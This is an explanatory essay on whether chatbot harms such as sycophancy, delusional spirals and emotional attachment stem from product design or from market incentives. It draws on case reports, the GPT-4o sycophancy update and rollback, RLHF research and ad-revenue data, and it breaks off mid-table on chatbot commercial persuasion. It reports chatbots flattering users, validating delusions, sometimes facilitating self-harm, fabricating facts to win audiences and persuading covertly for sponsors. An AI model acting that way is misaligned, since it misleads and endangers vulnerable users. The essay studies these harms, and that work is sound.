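# Does the harm technology firms do lie in their products or in the market around them? The case of chatbots

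## What does it mean to say that a harm lies in a product or in a market?

Hundreds of millions of people have started using chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some have been harmed by growing dependent on a chatbot, acting on its bad advice, or losing touch with reality over weeks of conversation with it. Some critics blame the product, meaning the choices a company made when it trained and designed the chatbot. Others blame the market, meaning the competition for users and the ways of earning money that reward those choices. People have argued about cars, and later social media, in the same terms.

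Whether a harm lies in the product or in the market matters because the two call for different remedies. A product-level fix changes one product's design, warnings or safeguards, whether a court, a regulator or the company itself orders it. A market-level change alters the payments, permissions or pressures that all competing firms face. Repairing a chatbot solves the problem if the fault lies in the product, but if it lies in the market, users may leave for an unrepaired chatbot that does the same harm.

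### A delusion and its explanations

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), by psychiatrists in San Francisco, describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder but no history of psychosis. After being on call and going about 36 hours without sleep, she began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. Among other things, she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. Some replies cautioned that the program could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She continued through another sleepless night and urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". Its replies came to include a list of her brother's online traces, a claim that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and the words "You're not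 crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. The delusion cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

On the product explanation, the trouble lay in how the chatbot answered. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts support. People have long had delusions about radio and television, but chatbots differ in that they reply. After reading Ms. A's chat logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had played a "facilitating or mediating role" in forming her beliefs. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) hypothesize that the program mirrors the user's wording, generates endless material fitted to that user's history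 and ideas, and validates the result, so that every exchange gives the next one more to build on. One experiment covered in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) fed the messages of simulated, increasingly deluded users to several chatbots. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, which suggests that designers have some control over this.

The market explanation starts with a company's possible reasons for selling a chatbot that answers like this. A firm that earns more when people return more often has a motive for engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product to increase how often and how long people use it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) traces warm, validating chatbots to that motive. Several of the study's participants did the same, and one thought the questions at the end of every reply were a trick borrowed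 from social media. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) isolated the pressure to win an audience in an experiment that trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models sold more, won more votes and drew more engagement, but they also misdescribed products and made up facts, though nobody had asked them to deceive. The experiment shows that such a mechanism is possible, but not that it produced the sentences Ms. A read. Sycophancy may also arise from training without any commercial plan behind it. Users disagree about the cause. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some called it a by-product of training and many called it a business decision.

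A third possibility is that the main causes lie in users' circumstances and in society at large. Ms. A was grieving, sleepless and taking prescription stimulants, and by her own account had long been prone to "magical thinking". *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (2025) places chatbots in a line of technologies that patients have incorporated into their delusions, although the commentary acknowledges that a fluent, responsive system raises the risk. Loneliness and scarce mental health care also predate chatbots, and they help explain why people confide in them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), a second case report, converts to about 560,000 people. That figure comes from automated analysis of conversations. It doesn't show how much illness chatbots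 cause, because it includes everyone who seemed ill while using the chatbot, even those who would have been just as ill without it.

### Cause, responsibility and remedy

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: what caused the harm, who is responsible for it, and which remedy would reduce it. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), a commentary on companion chatbots (those built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support), is typical. It lists missing safeguards, then "addictive" features that it attributes to a business model based on engagement, and concludes that the law should keep minors away from these products. Such a ban may be good policy, but it would leave both the design and the business model unchanged for adults, so the diagnosis supports the ban much less than the order of the argument makes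 it seem.

Showing that one factor caused a harm does not make another factor less of a cause. Ms. A's episode may have required the lost sleep, the stimulants and the validating replies together. If so, removing any one of them would have prevented it, and there is no single "real" cause to find.

Responsibility depends on other facts, such as what a company could foresee and what it could have done. *Engagement-Optimized Care* makes this point about sycophancy: whether designers chose it or training produced it and the company left it alone, its effects on vulnerable people were predictable. The choice of words can also imply who is to blame without any argument. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people do blame Boeing for the "accidents" of its 737 MAX aircraft, whereas calling a problem "structural"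 suggests that no person or organisation was in the wrong. But a firm under heavy competitive pressure still decides what to sell, so it can be at fault even when the problem is structural.

Car safety shows how different the answers can be. Until the 1960s, American policy treated crashes as a matter of roads and drivers. Manufacturers sold size, power and speed, and regarded safety as a "sales dud", according to the government history *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021). A death might result from a driver's mistake, a door that sprang open on impact, and a market that gave manufacturers more reason to improve horsepower than doors. The lawyer Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in 1965, told senators that a car should protect people even when they are careless or drunk, because the car was the part "most under our control". His argument was about what to fix, and it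 holds whoever was to blame for the crash. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars.

Those standards are rules about a product. They prescribe how a car must perform and leave carmakers to earn their money as before. But a minimum standard of this kind is also a market-level change, because it binds every manufacturer at once, so no firm loses customers by meeting it. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, a statement from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. Some of the credit belongs to manufacturers who fitted the equipment voluntarily. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 63% of the net benefits to the rules rather than to voluntary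 fitting.

The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst are more sceptical in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. They read the regulator's own research as suggesting that factors other than safety technology would have produced much of the fall in death rates anyway. They find that recent rules have mostly spread equipment that carmakers were already adopting, but they say the early rules did force the industry to add features it saw little advantage in selling. So a rule about the product could reduce a harm that market pressure had sustained, though by how much is open to dispute.

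### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed a structural perspective, in which a technology's harms can come from the situation around it. They observed that analysts usually sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people who use a system unethically, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. Accidents cover systems that behave in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on "the last step in a causal chain", and so draw policy towards punishing the culprit or repairing the malfunction. Taking a structural perspective as well means asking how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, and how existing incentives shape the technology.

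Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed poor machine vision. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit because of its poor market prospects. Better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide.

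Ms. A's case fits neither of the older categories well. She coaxed the chatbot into role-play but meant no harm, and validating a user is close to what a friendly assistant is trained to do. But "structural" is a vague term, because nearly every harm has some structural cause. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that a category reserved for risks where such causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. It is more useful to name the specific pressure, and economics has terms for the likely ones.

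An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the buyer and seller, so the price does not reflect it. Road crashes are a standard example. According to CBS News' *US Study*, a report on federal estimates, people not directly involved pay roughly 75% of the costs, through insurance premiums, taxes and time lost in traffic. Chatbots fit the definition less neatly. When a paying subscriber falls ill, the burden on her family is an externality, but her own suffering is not, because she is the buyer. Economists would instead consider what she could have known about the risk. When advertisers pay, the user is not the buyer, so the price does not reflect harm to her.

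A collective action problem is a situation in which each party gains by acting alone in a way that leaves all of them worse off. If every chatbot maker flatters its users slightly more to win customers from the others, all of them may end up with the customers they had before and a product that people trust less. Switching costs are the money, effort, data or attachment a user loses by moving to a rival. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for a year, for example, leaves that history behind. A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a social network does when a user's friends join. Switching costs and network effects can both keep people using a harmful product when a safer one exists. Where they are weak, a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose users within days.

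### Two tests

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a way to distinguish the explanations. They define the structural view as assuming that, in many situations, the level of risk would barely change if one party behaved differently. Because this is a claim about what would happen, evidence can support or weaken it.

The design test involves putting a safer design into the same market, with the same rivals and sources of revenue, to see whether harm falls and whether the design lasts. The measure of harm has to include what happens to users who leave for a competitor. If harm falls and the safer design lasts, the result supports the product explanation, and changing the product may be enough. If harm falls but the company soon withdraws the design, the product was causing the harm and the market was keeping the harmful version in use.

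The payment test is whether a product's design changes when the firm keeps the same staff and technology but earns its money differently. A chatbot company might move from advertising to subscriptions, or have to pay for the injuries its product causes. If the design then changes, incentives were keeping it as it was. If it doesn't, the reason may be habit, a side effect of training, or users who want flattery under any business model.

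Ford ran something close to the design test in 1956. *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a study for the US transport department, describes how Ford fitted stronger door latches and a deep-centred steering wheel as standard, offered seat belts and padding as extras, and made safety a main theme of its advertising. A trade paper had warned the industry that "it will take courage for any one company to stand alone" in offering belts. The result for harm was good. Researchers at Cornell University studied thousands of crashes and found that doors came open up to 60% less often and that chest injuries fell by half. But the safety effort only partly survived. In January 1956, with General Motors pulling ahead, Ford's management ordered the safety theme played down, and by late summer it was gone from the advertisements. Ford kept the equipment on the next year's cars but added nothing new to it.

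The industry concluded that safety does not sell, and Weingroff repeats the story that the model flopped. Ronan disputes that story with sales figures. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% that year, while the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, so Ford's market share rose slightly. About one buyer in nine ordered belts, more than the suppliers could at first provide. If he is right, the managers' reading of the market ended the campaign more than customers did. A design can fail the survival half of the test because executives expect it to lose money, whether or not it does.

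Cars offer only a rough parallel for the payment test. Mashaw and Harfst observe that some forms of safety now sell, and that carmakers install many features before any rule requires them. Car designs changed along with what earned carmakers money. But crash ratings, lawsuits and the prospect of regulation arrived over the same decades, and nobody can say which of these developments caused the designs to change.

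Ms. A's case included a small, uncontrolled version of the design test. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on a newer model, GPT-5. She found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after a stretch of poor sleep while travelling, the delusions about her brother returned, this time largely without encouragement from the chatbot, and she needed a second, shorter stay. Pierre and colleagues count this in favour of the view that the chatbot's part was coincidental. The evidence is weak, since her medication and sleep had changed along with the model, and a first episode can leave a person more prone to another. Still, wherever the third possibility holds, we would expect a person to fall ill even after the design improves, as happened here.

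## How do design choices make a chatbot harmful?

The best reason for placing the harm in the product is that a company can change how its chatbot answers within days, while its competitors, prices and customers stay the same. One chatbot may encourage a delusion that another would question, because companies differ in how they train their models, which features they build around them and what they test before release.

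### Training on approval

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, companies have people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. The companies use those choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. Then they adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the people comparing replies slightly prefer those that agree with the user, the reward model gives such replies higher scores.

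Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight lean can grow. In their idealised version of the training,

P(reply after training) ∝ P(reply before training) × e^(β × score)

where β stands for how strongly the company optimises for the score. Suppose a user states a false belief, the model agrees half the time before this training, and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the usual statistical model, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of those odds, about 0.41. With β at 1, the trained chatbot agrees 60% of the time. With β at 5, the odds become 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, and it agrees 88% of the time. The raters are no more biased than before, but the company has optimised harder.

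More generally, sycophancy rises when a model's agreeing replies tend to score higher than its correcting ones. It hardly changes if the model was already almost certain to correct the user. Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement scores higher by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual quiz questions and generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, answers became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

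So training on approval doesn't always make a chatbot flatter people, and on most of these questions it discouraged flattery. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias toward agreement is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the replies, because someone with a mistaken belief will mark agreement as correct. The remedy they derive is to subtract points when a reply agrees with a false belief. This requires a program that reliably detects such agreement, because a chatbot trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

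### The April 2025 update

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings of ChatGPT's replies to their own messages. The update also changed how the model handled memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

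OpenAI's tests did not catch the update's sycophancy. The model generally did well on prepared questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one, and those who got the update seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. Some expert testers did report that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and released the update.

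OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, blamed the behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

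This comes close to an experiment. Within a week, OpenAI served two versions of one model to the same public, some 500 million people a week, and the behaviour changed with the version. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone planned the flattery, although a company might be slow to give it up when the A/B results were good. But the account is OpenAI's own, and it contains no measurements of sycophancy or of harm to users. Later tests of GPT-4o also found problems with the version that the rollback restored.

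### Warmth, memory and offers to continue

Designers also decide how human a chatbot seems. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials of the effect, which provide the best causal evidence on any of these features. The researchers altered the internal workings of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B to raise or lower its "relationship-seeking". At the highest setting the model joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and took a personal interest in the user, while at the lowest it was formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to the model at one of five settings for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

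People who got a warm version felt more attached to it than people who got a cold one. On a 100-point scale, they reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and felt about 10 points more understood. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the median model released in 2025 was a little over a quarter of the way from the neutral setting to the warmest. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A company that trains on people's reactions to single replies or short chats will therefore overestimate how much warmth they want in the long run.

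The case against memory is weaker. Remembering a user's history gives a chatbot more material for flattery and for building a delusion. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether the model could draw on a participant's earlier chats, and found no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people thought it was. Some users carry a chatbot's personality between conversations without the feature. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who had a chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted the message into a series of new conversations.

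Many replies also end by offering to do something more. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI play a user who suspected a vaccine conspiracy. ChatGPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo, then wrote it and offered to add a fake official denial, as the start of "a whole little dossier folder". The simulated user hadn't asked for either document. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* paraphrases a Reddit user with health anxiety, who complained that ChatGPT provided illness statistics on request and then made the spiral worse with "do you want me to" follow-ups.

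It is harder to show whether such features keep people talking. In the chat-log study, Moore and colleagues examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long as after other messages. When a user expressed such interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. But someone already absorbed in a chatbot will tend both to bring up romance and to stay longer, and Moore and colleagues accept that the influence could run either way.

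### Safeguards in long conversations

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages about a shared delusion, it is working mostly from that delusion. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *DelusionEval*, using real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They cut each conversation off at a message from the user, had a different model write the next reply, and used another AI to check that reply for 16 kinds of behaviour.

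When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, 30.0% of replies failed to discourage self-harm, and this rose to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were placed before the exchange. Part of this increase could come from the model copying the tone of earlier replies, so the researchers controlled for how often the same behaviour had already appeared. Every 100 extra messages still added about 4 percentage points to the rate of delusional replies, such as those that endorsed a delusion or claimed sentience, and about 6 points to the rate of replies that professed a bond with the user. Conversation length had no clear effect on sycophancy.

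Companies can design chatbots so that their suggestions to seek outside help don't fade during a long conversation. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often over a conversation of 20 exchanges. ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth exchange and less and less afterward, while ChatGPT-5 did so more often as the simulated user got worse. The timing matters because some people in long spirals reach a crisis. In the 19 chat logs, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of those cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

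### The same user, different chatbots

If design matters, chatbots on sale at the same time should treat the same troubled person differently. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) started from 18 reported cases of severe harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They used GPT-5 to turn these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. They also used it to script messages in which each user grew steadily more ill, following clinical models of how the condition develops. They gave the same scripts to four models, then used GPT-5-mini to classify whether each reply made further harm less likely, more likely or neither.

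GPT-5 made harm less likely in 86.7% of its replies on average, compared with 57.2% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, 43.8% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 25.8% for Euryale, a community-modified model popular for companionship and role-play. The four models did best on depression and suicide and worst on homicide and addiction. They handled early warning signs less well than open crises. Even GPT-5 scored 76.4% in the first clinical stage, compared with 93.0% in the fourth. The simulated users' age, sex and income explained 3.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the model, the type of harm and the stage of the crisis together explained 96.1%. That combined figure doesn't show how much the model contributed alone, but the gap between the best and worst models is large, at more than 60 points.

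The size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-5 wrote the scripts and a smaller version of it marked the answers, which may have favoured GPT-5. The models also ran without the system prompts and filters of a finished product, which can make a large difference. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface (API) as in the ordinary chat window. The four models also don't share one business model, since Google and Meta let anyone download theirs.

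Comparisons within one company come closer to isolating the effect of design, because the company and its way of earning money stay the same. Kirgis and colleagues ran half of their 56 conversations in the ordinary chat window, where ChatGPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as ChatGPT-5, weighted by severity. ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic remark per reply. Behaviour also changed without a new release. In August 2025 the version of ChatGPT-5 for programmers showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour, but by October it showed more protective than harmful behaviour.

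*DelusionEval* covers the GPT models over a longer period. The share of delusional replies rose from 32.3% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% with GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. When a reply should have discouraged self-harm or violence, GPT-4 Turbo did so 13.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 63.2% of the time. Results also differed widely between companies. A version of xAI's Grok 4.20 professed a bond with the user in 53.4% of replies, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.4 mini, although Moore and colleagues advise against using such figures to compare companies because the models' release dates differ.

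Anthropic's models changed just as sharply. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month in which a stressed, isolated and sleepless man slides towards psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4 never treated his state as a possible illness. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did by day 6, and on most days advised him to take a break from the chatbot. Two versions of GPT-5.1 raised the possibility of illness on days 7 and 14 but never advised him to step away. DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models engaged with his suspicions to the end. Each model had only one conversation, so some of the details may be due to chance. Models can also react too quickly. Sterna and colleagues judged that Claude Haiku 4.5, which used clinical language and sent the man away on day 3, medicalised him too early.

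In some experiments, adding a single safeguard made chatbots less harmful. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tested six models in 4,200 simulated conversations, matched so that the user was always distressed but only sometimes delusional. The models noticed distress equally well with or without a delusion, but differed in whether they acted on it. Having them first assess the user for delusions, with explicit guidance on how to respond, reduced harmful replies. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), chatbots that adjusted their replies to signs of delusion in the user's latest messages escalated substantially less.

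Newer versions of a model aren't reliably safer. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a favourable study of the mental health chatbot Ash, found that GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12.0% of prompts about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5.1 to 44.0% and GPT-5.2 to 29.0%. Ash gave them in 0.4% of cases. Even if the test suited Ash, that wouldn't explain why GPT-5.1 did so much worse than GPT-5.

### From a bad reply to an ill person

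All these comparisons score replies, and none includes a person who could fall ill. The scripted users in the Sterna and Archiwaranguprok simulations got worse whatever the chatbot wrote. Simulations can show that one design answers a sick person better than another, but not that the better answer keeps anyone well.

Case reports and chat logs involve real patients but have no comparison group. Many of the 19 people in the chat-log study came from a support group for users harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The logs can show what a chatbot wrote while someone was deluded, but not how many people had similar conversations and stayed well. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful. Heavy use can also be an early symptom, since a person entering mania sleeps little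 and talks a lot. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) warns that causes are hard to infer from such patients, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has yet established a causal link.

Prior illness may explain many of the cases. Sterna and colleagues cite evidence that a disproportionate number are first episodes of psychosis, so chatbots are not merely supplying new material to people with long-standing delusions. But a first episode often follows months of milder symptoms, so the illness may have been developing before the user's first message. Prior illness can explain why one user broke down and another didn't, but not why two models answer the same message differently. It therefore limits how much harm we can attribute to bad designs, but it doesn't make those designs any better.

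Surveys that follow users over time add a little evidence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense or intimate use had slightly lower well-being, apparently mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. The effects were small, and nearly two-thirds of the sample had dropped out. The survey also measured chatbot use and time with people at the same moment, so the link between them may arise because lonely people turn to chatbots.

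Only trials can establish the direction of cause, and ethics limits them to mild outcomes. Kirk and colleagues could randomly assign ordinary adults to a warmer chatbot, but it would be unethical to assign people at risk of psychosis to one that endorses delusions. The causal evidence is therefore strongest for attachment and weakest for psychosis and suicide. A better test would compare rates of crisis among users before and after a company changes its model. The companies hold the records, and Moore and colleagues have asked them to share anonymised data on such events with researchers.

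The benefits of chatbots should be counted too. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders had fewer symptoms after using a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list. The trial shows that the chatbot was better than nothing, which is the alternative many people face, but not that it works as well as other treatments. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies which found that companion chatbots reduce loneliness, but other studies associate them with more loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people that found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games that the control group had played proved more habit-forming than the companion. Kirk and colleagues found no measurable gain in psychological or social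 health after a month of use.

Averages can hide people who benefit a lot from a warm chatbot. Some of the Reddit users who were isolated or coping with trauma sought out ChatGPT's affirmation and found comfort in it. A cooler chatbot would be a loss for them, and a designer can't easily remove validation that reinforces delusions without also removing validation that comforts people. Still, participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones. A company could probably make its chatbot somewhat less warm without making it less useful to most people.

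## Why would a company build a chatbot this way?

If a company could make its chatbot less flattering without making it much worse for most users, it must have some reason for not doing so. The market explanation is that warm, agreeable chatbots keep people coming back, and companies with enormous bills need them to. Goutbeek (2026) makes the fullest version of this case in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. Goutbeek accepts that a chatbot's design determines whether it helps or harms people, then asks what leads companies to choose that design.

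Chatbot companies have raised huge sums from investors and need revenue to match. Most users pay nothing, so advertisers have to pay for them. Advertisers value attention and personal information, and people who feel close to a chatbot provide both and are slow to leave. Some steps in this argument are much better supported than others.

### Who pays for the free users

In October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and a reported 35 million of them subscribed to its Plus or Pro plans. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, cites press reports that OpenAI projected capital spending of $115 billion by 2029. A company in that position can persuade more people to pay, spend less on those who don't, or find someone else to pay for them.

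In January 2026, OpenAI announced plans to test ads in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the idea dystopian, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*. Search Engine Journal reports that Altman explained the change by saying many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay".

Goutbeek expects the rest to follow the history of social media. Investors first subsidise an excellent product to attract users. Once enough people depend on it, the company begins to serve advertisers instead and can let quality fall as far as switching costs allow. Meta earned 99% of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising. It could make Facebook worse without losing many people because their friends were all there.

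Chatbots lack the network effects that kept users on Facebook. People don't use ChatGPT to reach their friends, and a dissatisfied user can open a rival's free chatbot in a minute. Goutbeek argues that emotional attachment can keep chatbot users from leaving, as network effects did for Facebook.

### Attachment as a switching cost

A user who leaves a chatbot loses the history of their conversations and a manner of talking that can feel like a personality. A rival could import the history if the law or the companies allowed it, but no export file contains the manner of talking. Goutbeek expects both losses to grow as chatbots gain longer memories and adapt more closely to each person. If a warmer chatbot is harder to leave, a company has a commercial reason to build one, even if nobody there wants users to become dependent.

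People can't easily guard against this when they choose a chatbot, because few of them expect to become attached. Harrison Dupré reports in *Doctors Warn That AI Companions Are Dangerous* that in an MIT study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, only about 6.5% of members had set out to find companionship. Competition for new users therefore offers little protection against a harm that those users don't foresee.

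The evidence that attachment increases use is weaker. Goutbeek reports that the average Character.AI user talks for 93 minutes a day, nearly eight times as long as the average ChatGPT session. But that compares a whole day with a single sitting, and many people open ChatGPT several times a day. Character.AI also attracts people who already want long conversations with invented characters. Companion chatbots that answer a goodbye with lines such as "I'll miss you so much if you leave" are more telling. A model could pick up such lines from human writing without anyone intending it, but a company that notices them and keeps them does so by choice.

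In *Dual Public Health and Regulatory Dilemmas of "Relational" Artificial Intelligence* (NEJM AI, 2026), Peoples and Blumenthal-Barby describe a similar conflict between public health and the pressure to retain users, and add that companies under this pressure often resist regulation. Peoples, an emergency doctor, told Harrison Dupré in an interview that he didn't think companies wanted to put anyone at risk, but that they were "mostly beholden to their consumer base". If some of those customers are emotionally dependent, a company that listens to them is listening to people whose judgement its own product has affected. Peoples also thought that no company wanted to be the first to give up an advantage, which would make this a collective action problem. The NEJM AI article is a short argument about incentives, not a study of how any company made its decisions.

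### What advertisers get from ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, to logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that advertising had reached an annualised $1 billion. By late October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

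In early December OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the higher figure followed Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. OpenAI projects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, so even at the holiday pace advertising would bring in less than a tenth of that, far less than subscriptions and business customers.

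OpenAI matches ads to the topic of a conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). A language model interprets what the user wants across several messages before advertisers' bids compete in an auction (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). OpenAI has also tested ads that appear while the user waits for a reply (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). Advertisers never see the conversations, only totals such as views and clicks, but OpenAI can still earn money from an intimate conversation by selling ads matched to it. Goutbeek quotes a former OpenAI researcher who warned on resigning that advertising "built on that archive" of conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet understands.

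OpenAI's rules block the most obvious abuse. When the test began, the company barred ads near discussions of health, mental health and politics, and on accounts whose users seemed to be under 18. It presented these as rules for the test period, but said it would always keep ads from influencing answers, keep conversations private and leave users in control.

While those rules hold, the link from advertising to emotional dependence is weaker than Goutbeek suggests. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as sales. Someone who spends ten minutes choosing accounting software may click on an ad, but a bereaved person who talks about the loss for four hours may bring in almost no ad revenue, because no ad can appear beside a conversation about mental health. Advertisers pay most directly for influence over a purchase, though attachment still has some value to them,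 since people who trust a chatbot are more likely to ask it what to buy.

### How well a chatbot can sell

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that measured that influence. In them, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, which either listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, or was instructed to persuade the participant to choose one.

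| How sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, listed first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

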